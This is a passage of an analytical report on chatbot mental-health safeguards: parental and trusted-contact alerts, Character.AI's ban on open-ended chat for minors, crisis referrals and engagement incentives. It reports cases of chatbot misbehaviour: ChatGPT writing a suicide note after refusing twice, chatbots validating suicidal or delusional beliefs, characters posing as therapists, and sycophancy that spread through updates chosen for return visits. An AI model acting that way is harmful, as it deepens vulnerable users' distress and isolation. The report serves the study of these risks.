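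Platformer noted in September 2025 that no other chatbot maker had introduced such alerts. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Google's Gemini Under 13 as High Risk, the same rating as ChatGPT 5, even though it has protections designed for children. Character.AI combined age checks with a ban on open-ended chat for minors, an approach that depends less on parents.

### Privacy and safety at home

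Parental alerts rely on the parent to help. Platformer gives the example of a queer teenager whose suicidal thoughts stem partly from an unsupportive family. A parent who read the teenager's exact words could make things worse. OpenAI responds to this risk by withholding the conversation from parents. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth wellbeing, told Platformer that the aim was to give parents enough information to act while preserving some privacy.

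This keeps the teenager's words private but still reveals that something is wrong. A teenager can link to only one parent at a time, so if that parent is violent or is the source of the distress, the alert goes to the wrong person. Requiring the teenager's consent offers some protection but lowers enrolment. Letting teenagers name another trusted adult would work better for these families.

Critics also object that the controls shift work from the company to parents. An expert quoted by Consumer Reports says the controls create an "illusion of control" while leaving parents to find and change the settings. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* reports OpenAI's reply that the teenage version should be safe even without parental controls. That is the right goal, but the Institute's results on crisis referrals suggest that OpenAI has not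 reached it.

Age estimation raises a privacy problem for adults as well. Proton, which sells privacy products, argues that age estimation could make giving up personal information a normal condition of using a chatbot. Biometric Update, in *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's*, criticizes OpenAI for not plainly labeling the selfie check as biometric. OpenAI says that it never sees the selfie or ID, and that adults can generally keep using ChatGPT without verifying if they accept the teenage settings. Adults who want those restrictions removed have less choice about verifying.

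### Are teenagers the right group?

The people in the 185 reports of harm that Morrin and colleagues studied had a median age of 35, and the middle half were between 27 and 45. Only 13 reports (7.0%) concerned someone under 18, and another 14 gave no usable age. Even if all 14 concerned minors, a perfect safeguard for minors would not have applied to at least 85% of the cases.

This is good evidence that serious reported harm also affects adults. It doesn't show that minors are at lower risk, because the sample is self-selected and harmed teenagers may be less likely than harmed adults to appear in it.

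The 185 reports are compatible with minors facing either lower or higher risk than adults, depending on how likely harmed minors are to appear in them. For a rough calculation, suppose minors make up 10% of users and 7% of reports. If harmed minors are as likely to appear in the reports as harmed adults, a minor's risk is about two-thirds of an adult's. If they are only a third as likely to appear, a minor's risk is about twice an adult's.

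Minors were 12 of the 95 people who reported on themselves, but only one of the 90 people whom others reported on, even though 40 of those 90 reports came from first-degree relatives, a group that includes parents. Perhaps few parents knew that a chatbot was involved, a lack of oversight that alerts are meant to correct. Or parents may have taken their concerns to a doctor or a lawyer instead. To measure risk by age, researchers would have to recruit users of all ages before anyone reported harm, then follow them over time.

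## Ending open-ended chat for minors on Character.AI

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to anyone it identified as under 18. The ban rests on the assumption that this format is unsafe for minors, however carefully the company controls individual replies. ChatGPT's teenage version, by contrast, still lets a 15-year-old talk to the chatbot for hours.

### What Character.AI offered

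Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Users create most of its characters. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of its young users, counts more than 10 million characters. A user can keep up chats with any number of them, and new characters send emails inviting people to talk. The study also cites reports of teenagers using the service for up to seven hours a day.

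Australia's eSafety Commissioner notes that Character.AI markets its product as "AI that feels alive". According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), some characters called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice.

### The Setzer case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion deal (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The suit alleged that a chatbot character drew him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

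In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled lawsuits over harm to teenagers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Garcia's case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

Her allegations point to more than one cause. Sexual messages and encouragement of suicidal thoughts are faults in individual replies, which a good filter could in principle block, but emotional dependence can grow over months of messages that would each pass the filter.

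### From filters to removal

Character.AI first tried to change what its characters wrote. On the day Garcia sued, it introduced measures to stop minors from having sexual conversations with chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It also released a separate version for teenagers and later added parental controls and stricter filters. Kentucky nonetheless alleged in January 2026 that the product lacked parental controls and adequate filtering.

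On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Its chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, said that for teenagers chatbots "are not the way for entertainment". The company was also facing lawsuits, so concern about the format may not have been its only reason.

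The change had four parts:

- **A time limit.** Minors could chat for at most two hours a day, and the company would lower the limit over the following weeks.
- **Removal.** By 25 November, minors would lose open-ended chat altogether. They could still read their old conversations, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*.
- **Age checks.** The company would combine its own age-estimation model with outside tools such as Persona. Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025) reports that users flagged as minors would go to the teenage version until it too lost chat.
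- **Replacements.** Minors could make videos, streams and stories with the characters. The main replacement, Stories, launched on 25 November.

YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* describes Stories as a choose-your-own-adventure format. The user picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as a structured plot unfolds.

### The format as a cause

In open-ended chat, a teenager can write anything, a character always answers, and nothing ends the exchange. None of the six causes matches this format exactly, but it could contribute to several. Drift has time to develop over a long conversation, and a teenager who confides in a character every night may confide less in other people.

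Roleplay also makes a bad pattern harder to correct. ChatGPT can question a user's belief without leaving its role as an assistant, but a chatbot playing a devoted partner would have to break character to point out that the relationship was replacing the user's friends, which would spoil the roleplay the user came for.

A reply can contribute to this pattern without looking dangerous. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, the study of teenagers' Reddit posts, paraphrases a user whose character seemed upset whenever the user planned to be away. A reviewer might find nothing to block in one such message, even though a lonely 14-year-old who received it every evening might start staying home.

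Retraining, routing and special rules for under-18s all keep the conversation and try to improve the replies, so they have to work on every message. Stories removes the free-form chat, so a girl who thinks nobody would miss her has much less opportunity to tell a character that. The character then has less opportunity to agree with her, but also less opportunity to point her to help.

If the open-ended format causes the harm, we would expect some minors to be harmed even in chats where reviewers can find no bad reply. We would also expect less harm when the same model gives minors structured stories instead. There seems to be no published test of either prediction.

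Kirk and colleagues found sadness among participants after chats with relationship-seeking chatbots. Everyone in their trial used the chat format, so the chatbot's behaviour must matter too, which counts against the strongest version of this explanation. But the participants were adults having short chats, so the trial can't show that a more distant character would be safe for a teenager who talks to it for hours.

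A different format can also carry harmful content. Kentucky alleges that Stories exposes minors to violence and to explicit and romantic relationships. If so, the company still needs the filters it found insufficient for chat.

### How many minors the ban reaches

The ban covers only users whom Character.AI identifies as minors. Six weeks after the ban took effect, Kentucky alleged that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false date of birth. In October 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general also told a court that minors could get around the ban, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

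These are allegations, and neither includes an error rate. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* also reports that young people still got access, but it calls this evidence anecdotal. It describes the ban as still to come, so it is better evidence about the company's earlier age rules than about the ban.

Character.AI's records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, of which more than 2.1 million, or about 10%, had a declared age under 18. SiliconANGLE reported that the company would lose about 10% of its 20 million users because of the ban. If that estimate also relied on declared ages, it left out teenagers who had claimed to be adults.

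If one in ten of the other 19.5 million accounts also belonged to a minor, there would be 1.95 million undeclared minors' accounts, almost as many as the declared ones. A ban based on declared ages would then cover 52% of minors' accounts, or 76% if the age-estimation model also caught half of the undeclared ones. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and one person can have several accounts, but the example shows that the ban's coverage depends heavily on how many teenagers lied about their age.

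Age checks can also drive people away without establishing their age. The Reddit study describes a user who left a companion platform after it restricted the account and asked for a face check, because the user feared identification or hacking. Such a person might appear in the platform's figures as a minor removed by the ban.

### Where excluded teenagers go

Nobody seems to have measured how many teenagers moved to another service. Character.AI had no close rival among teenagers. *What Parents Can See* (2026), another study of Reddit posts, found that when teenagers' posts named a platform, 62% named Character.AI, 2.6% Janitor AI and 0.2% Candy AI. These counts can't show where people went after losing access, but they suggest that many would have had to try something new.

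Minors who move to other platforms would not necessarily be safer. In his *AI Companions Presentation*, Robb lists popular companion platforms, including Replika, and notes that Common Sense Media rates all of them unacceptable for under-18s. Meta has also barred minors from its AI chatbots, but general assistants such as ChatGPT remain open to teenagers.

How much the ban reduces harm depends on how many minors move to another service and how risky that service is. Suppose the ban reaches 76% of minors and 40% of those move to an equally risky service. Harm would fall by 46%, because only the other 60% of those reached would avoid the risk. If the new service were twice as risky, harm would fall by only 15%. If it were more than two and a half times as risky, the ban would increase harm overall.

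This calculation assumes that users who move to another service are no more vulnerable than those who stop, but the most attached users may have the strongest reason to look for a replacement.

### Losing a source of support

Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that some teenagers were upset when the ban began. The Reddit study helps explain why some users valued companion chatbots. One user found it easier to describe panic through a roleplay scene than to tell someone directly. Another tried out pronouns in a chat before using them with people. A third wrote that an app had helped their mental health but that they lost access because they were a minor.

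Users in the study often supported protection for minors but wanted limits on sexual material, time to adjust and alternatives. Character.AI gave them 27 days from the announcement to the final cut-off. It is unknown whether that was enough, because the company does not seem to have published any follow-up of the users who lost access.

Suddenly losing access can distress someone who depends on a chatbot. One user in the study reported a panic attack on waking to find a site unavailable. Such distress is a reason to withdraw access gradually, but it is also evidence of the dependence that the ban is meant to prevent. Drexel University (2026) describes research in which teenagers themselves worried that their attachments to companion chatbots were becoming unhealthy and affecting their lives offline.

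The Reddit accounts can't show whether benefit or harm is more common, because they aren't a representative sample of young users. The researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, then used a language model to judge, with reasonable accuracy, which were likely to come from teenagers. The accounts also don't show how their writers fared after losing access. The closest experiment, the Stanford-led trial of giving up AI assistants, mostly tested the loss of a practical tool.

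Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues against blanket bans that cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Researchers writing in The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) say that Character.AI's ban also ended young users' creative and playful experiments.

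### Why removal may still be the safest choice

A minor who no longer talks to a character can't receive a validation failure from it, whether the model has learned to seek approval, fails to recognise danger or gets worse over a long chat. The other safeguards for minors can't guarantee this. ChatGPT for Teens keeps the chat format, and Common Sense Media found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

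Ambrose's alternative also depends partly on parental controls, and ChatGPT's alerts to parents performed poorly in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. A targeted safeguard preserves what teenagers value, but some dangerous conversations will get through.

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, called the ban a step in the right direction, apparently a big one, in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. His endorsement carries some weight because he had good reason to criticise the company, but he was judging the announcement, not its results.

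The case for removing open-ended chat for minors is stronger for companion characters than for general assistants, because the relationship is both much of a companion's appeal and the source of the danger. A teenager banned from ChatGPT would also lose help with homework. A company could make the removal of companion chat less harmful by phasing out access more slowly for heavy users and helping them find human support before the cut-off.

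### Adults and the next owner

Adults kept open-ended chat, and teenagers can regain it at 18, although most of the reports of harm that Morrin and colleagues coded concerned adults. In 2026 Character.AI announced further measures for people who express thoughts of self-harm and closer monitoring of conversations (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). These measures keep the open-ended format and rely on the company recognising danger.

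The company also still earns money from continued use, through subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. But by August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month, and it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said in its filings that legal costs contributed, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. The ban's effect on revenue is unclear.

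The bankruptcy showed how fragile a voluntary ban can be. In 2025 Anand said the decision would stand regardless of user backlash, according to a Mashable story carried by CCStartup. A year later the company had another chief executive and was looking for a buyer. The attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse the restriction, and asked that any sale require both limits on minors' open-ended chat and age checks that did not rely only on a stated birthdate. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft sale contract contained none of their nine conditions. *It's Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues that chatbot companies should have legal duties rather than voluntary commitments.

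On 2 December 2026 Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. A court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the buyer is committed to maintaining the platform's safety standards, and that no accounts or data of under-18 users will transfer. But this exclusion relies on the same age records as the ban. If a 15-year-old has passed as an adult, the new owner will presumably receive the account and its chat history, and the teenager will still be able to talk to the characters.

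## Referral to hotlines, trusted contacts and clinicians

Unlike Character.AI's ban, which ends the conversation in which a minor might get a harmful reply, a referral leaves the conversation open and is meant to bring in a person who can help. It assumes that the user is in danger partly because of isolation, meaning that nobody able to help is in touch with them, and that they will accept help when a chatbot suggests it.

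### Six ways to involve a person

The table runs roughly from the least intrusive way to the most intrusive.

| Path | Who acts | Consent needed | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline message | The chatbot shows a number and the user calls it | None to show it; the user decides whether to call | The model misses the danger, or the user ignores the message |
| Direct connection | The user taps a button to call, text or chat with a helpline | The user's tap | The line is busy, or the user gives up on explaining everything again |
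| Suggestion to call someone | The user contacts a friend, relative or therapist | The user's | The user has nobody, or is too ashamed to call |
| Alert to a chosen contact | The company sends a message and the contact checks in | The user's and the contact's, both in advance | Few people enrol, software misses the danger, or the contact is asleep |
| Access to a clinician | The company makes the connection and a clinician takes over | The user's, including for any sharing of chats | Too few clinicians are free, or the user hides the danger from them too |
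| Report to emergency services | The company reports the user, and police or medics respond | Possibly none | The alarm is false, or the visit frightens the user |

For adults at risk of suicide, ChatGPT offers every measure down to the alert. OpenAI doesn't seem to offer access to clinicians, and its stated policy on police reports covers danger to other people.

### Hotline messages

The company ThroughLine supplies the helplines that ChatGPT shows for the user's location, and the user can contact one with a click. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes small messages, such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in", that appear when software detects possible distress in what the user types or in pages the user opens in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. OpenAI's break reminder also had the heading "Just checking in", so someone used to closing the reminder might close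 an offer of help without reading it.

OpenAI doesn't pass the user's chats to the helpline. This protects privacy, but after spending an hour explaining himself to ChatGPT, the unemployed man would have to start again with a stranger.

No published study seems to have tested whether these messages lead people to call. Platformer points out that users can easily ignore them. OpenAI doesn't share chats with helplines or monitor the calls, so matching a message to a call would be difficult. But the company could count clicks, or show differently worded messages to randomly chosen users and compare how many contact a helpline.

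A message also has to appear before anyone can act on it. KSL's *ChatGPT's responses to suicide, addiction, sexual assault crises raise questions* covers a 2023 study in which ChatGPT offered resources such as a hotline number for about 22% of serious public health questions. The Youth AI Safety Institute found a similar share in its 2026 tests of ChatGPT for Teens, but it used different questions, so the results don't rule out an improvement.

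On a page it drafted with ThroughLine, OpenAI tells users that research shows talking to a crisis counsellor significantly reduces distress and can stop people acting on suicidal thoughts. The page names no study, and ThroughLine has an interest in whether calls are seen to help. Good evidence is hard to get because researchers can't ethically turn suicidal callers away at random. Comparing how callers feel before and after a call is easier, but people tend to call at their worst moments, and some would have felt better a few hours later without calling.

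Showing a hotline number is still justified even if its effect is small, because the message places almost no burden on the user and directs them to a trained listener who can ask about immediate danger.

Other chatbot companies use similar messages. In December 2025, Anthropic described a classifier that looks for suicidal thoughts in Claude chats, including in fictional scenarios, and shows a banner with ThroughLine's helplines. Checking fictional scenarios could identify users who disguise real plans as stories.

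Character.AI introduced a pop-up in 2024 that directs users to the US crisis line when they type certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. A phrase-based trigger would probably miss the unemployed man, who wrote only that his family would be better off without him. Even when the pop-up appears, a user who believes that the character is a therapist may see no reason to call anyone else.

### How Trusted Contact works

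A suggestion to call someone is often vague. In *What Do AI Chatbots Have to Say for Themselves*, Hepburn tried crisis language on ChatGPT, which replied that people cared about her and that reaching out to a trusted friend, relative or mental health professional could help. This reply leaves the user to decide whom to contact and what to say.

Trusted Contact lets an adult choose someone in advance and lets OpenAI initiate contact with that person. OpenAI launched it on 7 May 2026, seven months after it began sending alerts to parents. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) lists trusted contacts in a plan for the 120 days from 2 September 2025, so the feature launched about four months late against that plan. OpenAI had said only that it would try to launch as many of the planned improvements as possible in 2025.

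OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process:

1. The user nominates one other adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. The nominee gets an invitation and has one week to accept. Until then the feature is inactive. If the nominee declines, the user can choose someone else.
3. Software monitors the user's chats for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. When it finds some, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to begin.
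5. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app. It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice. It contains no chat details or transcript.

Every step after the warning in step 4 depends on it because, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, no human reviews the conversation unless the user has received the warning. Warning the user is fair and might prompt them to call the contact. But someone who panics could try to remove the contact during the review, since OpenAI allows removal at any time. Others may stop confiding in ChatGPT or continue in a different account.

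The contact learns very little. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* asks them to check in calmly, listen, ask directly about suicide if they are worried, and help the person find more support. It says that asking doesn't increase suicidal thoughts, citing research in general terms. A contact who can't reach the person should try another way or another trusted person, and should call emergency services if there may be immediate danger. OpenAI stresses that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the person safe, which is reasonable but also means that nobody is responsible if the contact sleeps through the message.

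### What doesn't trigger an alert

As with the alerts to parents, delusion or mania alone would not activate Trusted Contact. OpenAI described the trigger as self-harm in the launch announcement and now describes it as suicide on the help page. It is unclear whether the detection also changed.

If the woman with the number plates had nominated her sister, the sister would therefore hear nothing about the code. Some delusions are also physically dangerous without a wish to die. In August 2025 OpenAI gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock. That user could kill someone on the road, but nothing in the message is about suicide.

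OpenAI could add psychosis and mania to the triggers for alerting a trusted contact, but false alarms would be harder to correct than they are for suicide risk. A contact can ask a friend directly about suicidal thoughts, but telling someone with paranoid beliefs that a company has been reading their messages and has contacted their sister might confirm the delusion.

### Can the reviewers keep up?

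OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how often it meets its one-hour target. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. If the Trusted Contact team is as short-staffed, its reviews will probably take longer than an hour.

Wider use of the trusted-contact feature would add to the reviewers' work. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. At the rate OpenAI estimated in 2025, about 1.5 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 5% of these people had a trusted contact and each needed one five-minute review a week, the team would need 6,250 hours a week, the work of about 156 full-time staff. If half had one, the team would need more than 1,500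 staff.

The true load could be lower, because OpenAI sends only serious concerns to reviewers, or higher, because software also flags harmless chats. Either way, a company that promotes the feature without hiring reviewers will slow its alerts.

Nobody seems to have independently tested whether Trusted Contact's alerts arrive. The nearest evidence is a report, covered by Chakarian (2026) in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, that the equivalent alerts for teenagers failed to reach parents.

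### NPR's test and the experts' views

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reports on whether users find out that Trusted Contact exists. ChatGPT had never mentioned it to the journalist Rhitu Chatterjee, her editor or several other users they asked. When Chatterjee's colleague Megan Lim opened a new account, the app asked her to pick a voice but didn't mention Trusted Contact. Lim then asked about it, and ChatGPT replied that it saw no such feature and suggested she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after Chatterjee insisted that the feature was OpenAI's own.

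OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact was not yet available in voice chat, which may explain the denial. A spokesperson said that in typed chats, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up the feature when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. A suggestion at that point comes late, because the nominee then has up to a week to accept. OpenAI said adoption was good but gave no figures.

One new account and a handful of existing users are enough to show that a person can join ChatGPT, or use it for months, without hearing about the feature, but too few to estimate how many people miss it. The earlier calculation of reach suggests that mentioning the feature at sign-up might do more good than improving the detector.

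Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally every user would be offered the feature before an emergency. She had earlier called it a small step in the right direction. She worried that people can avoid it by using another account, and that a nominee who doesn't accept could add to the user's distress. She also thought it put the responsibility back on the user.

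The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs the suicide prevention non-profit Now Matters Now, tried the set-up and found it simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset. She supports the feature partly because people who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts told her in focus groups that they would like to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. But these people already belonged to peer support groups, so they knew from experience that talking to others can help.

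Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that people who have never told anyone will respond to a chatbot's nudge. Many people seriously considering suicide believe that they are a burden. The unemployed man fits this description, so he has a reason not to nominate anyone in his family. A trained clinician could work through that belief with him while helping him choose a contact, and Lockman says a chatbot can't do the same. She still sees the feature as another chance to connect people.

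### The Rottenberg case

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) draws on nearly 1,800 pages of her chats, shared by her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley. Her parents chose not to sue OpenAI.

Rottenberg had people who could help, including a close friend. She had moved in with her parents, who found her a local therapist and arranged for doctors to look into her physical symptoms. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself. But she told none of them how bad things were, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. She did tell ChatGPT, which she had set up as a therapist called Harry using a prompt from Reddit.

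When Reiley's daughter disclosed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan that included seeing a therapist, considering medication, writing a safety plan and calling 988. It is unclear whether she called. Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore, probably because so much of it was in bullet points.

Much of the advice directed Rottenberg to help she already had, but she lacked a way to tell those people the truth. Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, says ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist, and could have helped her find a way to do it. Whiteside also saw shame in the chats that ChatGPT neither recognised nor questioned. A more useful referral might have been, "What makes this hard to say to your therapist? We could write the first two sentences now, and you could read them out on Thursday."

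Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have come out in her relationships, and Rottenberg might still be alive. Nobody can test this for one person, and shame might have kept Rottenberg silent anyway. But if Reiley is right, the chatbot helped cause the isolation that its referrals presupposed.

### Different kinds of isolation

Someone can be isolated because they have nobody, or because they hide what matters from the people they have. A hotline suits someone who has nobody, since a stranger will answer. Trusted Contact can't help that person because they have no one to nominate.

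An alert could do more than a hotline number for someone who is hiding their thoughts, because it gives other people information they lack. Rottenberg's parents were in the same house and eager to help, so a message that suicide had come up might have changed a great deal. Trusted Contact didn't exist then, and even if it had, she would have had to nominate somebody. But she mostly used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, such as finding recipes, editing her CV and choosing a name for a puppy. She would have been more likely to accept an invitation to add a contact during one of those chats than during a crisis.

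Neither path works well for people who don't think they need help. The woman with the number plates believes she has made a discovery. She may have a sister and a doctor she could phone, and still see no reason to mention her sleep to either. Before a referral could help her, the chatbot would have to stop confirming her belief in the code.

Users can also become more isolated during the chats, as they did in many of the reports that Morrin and colleagues coded. By June, a user may no longer speak to the contact they chose in January, so a company could ask users every few months whether that contact is still a good choice.

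### What became of the clinician network

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach directly through ChatGPT, ideally before a crisis, but warned that this would take time. That October Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer that connecting people with mental health experts was still "exploratory work". OpenAI's February 2026 update promised Trusted Contact but did not mention the network. OpenAI does not seem to have launched the network or announced that it has dropped the idea.

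Clinicians influence what ChatGPT writes, but users can't speak to one through it. OpenAI's Global Physicians Network, despite its name, advises the company and doesn't treat users. More than 80 licensed experts helped build MentalHealthBench, a set of tests for chatbots' replies that OpenAI published in September.

The network would probably be hard to build. If 10% of 1.5 million people at risk each week accepted one session, and each clinician could hold 25 sessions a week, OpenAI would need roughly 6,000 clinicians. Talkspace, a US teletherapy company, has that many licensed professionals on its platform, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Clinicians also generally need a licence for the place where the patient lives, and ChatGPT has users almost everywhere.

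Talkspace already had therapists when it added an AI agent that offers everyday support and escalates signs of risk. This shortens the path from chatbot to clinician, but it mostly serves people who have already looked for therapy. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, include people who came for something unrelated, such as a recipe.

Wilcox suggests that companies work with services such as 988 so that a trained person could join the conversation and ask what is going on, a smaller step than a treatment network. The user would not have to look up a number or start again, and the counsellor could see what the chatbot had been writing. Such a service would need clear consent, since many people confide in a chatbot because no human is listening.

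### Reports to emergency services

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In the most serious cases of self-harm risk, ChatGPT directs users to emergency help, but they have to make the call themselves. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations.

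According to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, Sam Altman has suggested an exception, saying it may be reasonable to alert the authorities when minors express suicidal intent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no breakdown, and its announcement was about violence, so the figure is not evidence that OpenAI now reports suicidal users.

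A report is the only one of the six paths that can help someone who has nobody and refuses everything else, but the number of people involved is a serious obstacle. Two hundred referrals a quarter is about 15 a week. If OpenAI reported just one in a thousand of the 1.5 million people who may show signs of suicidal planning each week, it would make 1,500 reports a week.

Many of those reports would be mistaken, and a police visit could terrify a person who already believes that someone is watching them. Users who heard about such visits might also stop mentioning suicide to ChatGPT, which would weaken the other safeguards. Crisis lines sometimes involve emergency services too, but only after a trained listener has talked to the caller and, where possible, tried to agree on a plan. Leaving the decision to that listener seems safer than making it from a transcript, provided the user calls.

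### When validation continues after a referral

A referral can limit harm without changing how the chatbot replies. In Rottenberg's case, ChatGPT recommended 988 and professional help. It also refused twice to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one when she asked a third time. If both sides' accounts of the Raine case are right, ChatGPT gave both referrals and validation there too.

Suppose the unemployed man has nominated his sister as his trusted contact after all. ChatGPT agrees that his family would be better off without him, the software flags the chat, and a reviewer sends her an alert within the hour. She calls him, and the call may save his life. But she learned from the alert only that suicide had come up. She doesn't know that a chatbot has been agreeing with him, so she may not think to dispute what it wrote. After the call, the chat is still on his phone, and ChatGPT's agreement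 is still part of the context for its next reply.

When a conversation is flagged for human review, ChatGPT could also retract what it had written, or OpenAI could move the user to a new chat that keeps the warning signs but leaves out ChatGPT's agreement with them. OpenAI's descriptions of Trusted Contact mention neither step.

Evaluators should score a chatbot's referral separately from the rest of its reply. A message that refers the man to 988 and then tells him that it makes sense to be done contains both a referral and a validation failure.

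## Engagement and retention incentives

A company decides which version of a model to release before the chatbot can refer anyone to a hotline. Commercial goals can influence that decision and make validating replies more common, even if nobody at the company wants that result.

### How return visits can select for validation

OpenAI released HH, the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, after users in an A/B test liked it and came back to it more often. A company that chooses updates this way can accidentally make its chatbot more validating. If people return slightly more often to a version that agrees with them, the company releases that agreeableness to everyone along with the qualities its staff wanted.

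Suppose a company compares ten candidate versions of a chatbot and releases the one people return to most often, without considering how much it validates users. If the correlation between validation and return visits is only 0.3, the winner will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on return visits and about 0.46 above it on validation (0.3 × 1.54). Over five such updates, each starting from the last winner and with candidates varying as much as before, validation would rise by about 2.3 standard deviations. The fifth winner would then validate users more than about 99% of versions from the original distribution would.

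The harm would barely show in the test results. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about 70 of 100,000 test users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose 60% of all users normally return each day. If a new version led all 70 to return daily, the overall daily return rate would rise by less than 0.03 percentage points, and staff would count that increase as a gain.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. He recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues saw no reason to care whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the company.

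User preferences also shaped GPT-4o's training. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reports that early versions trained heavily on these preferences improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. But the model was so popular that engineers kept using the preferences in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

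### Time, returns, subscriptions and advertising

"Engagement" can mean several things, and each puts a different pressure on a chatbot.

| Commercial goal | What it rewards | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Longer sessions | Most directly in apps that show ads; OpenAI says it doesn't judge ChatGPT mainly by this |
| Return visits | Coming back, even briefly | ChatGPT, where OpenAI tracks daily, weekly and monthly returns |
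| Subscriptions and purchases | A product people keep paying for | ChatGPT's Go, Plus and Pro plans; Character.AI; add-ons in Replika, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz |
| Advertising | More users and more time | Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz; OpenAI has planned it for ChatGPT |

The entries for Replika, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz date from 2025, so those companies may have since changed how they earn money. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that OpenAI postponed its work on advertising in December 2025 to concentrate on ChatGPT's quality. By June 2026, state attorneys general were demanding OpenAI's records on advertising.

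A company that sells flat-fee subscriptions has less reason to want long sessions, because every reply uses computing power. It still benefits if a user feels unable to cancel. The woman with the number plates might spend only ten minutes a day on her code and be an especially profitable subscriber, because she would use little computing power and keep paying.

### The "Code Orange" memo

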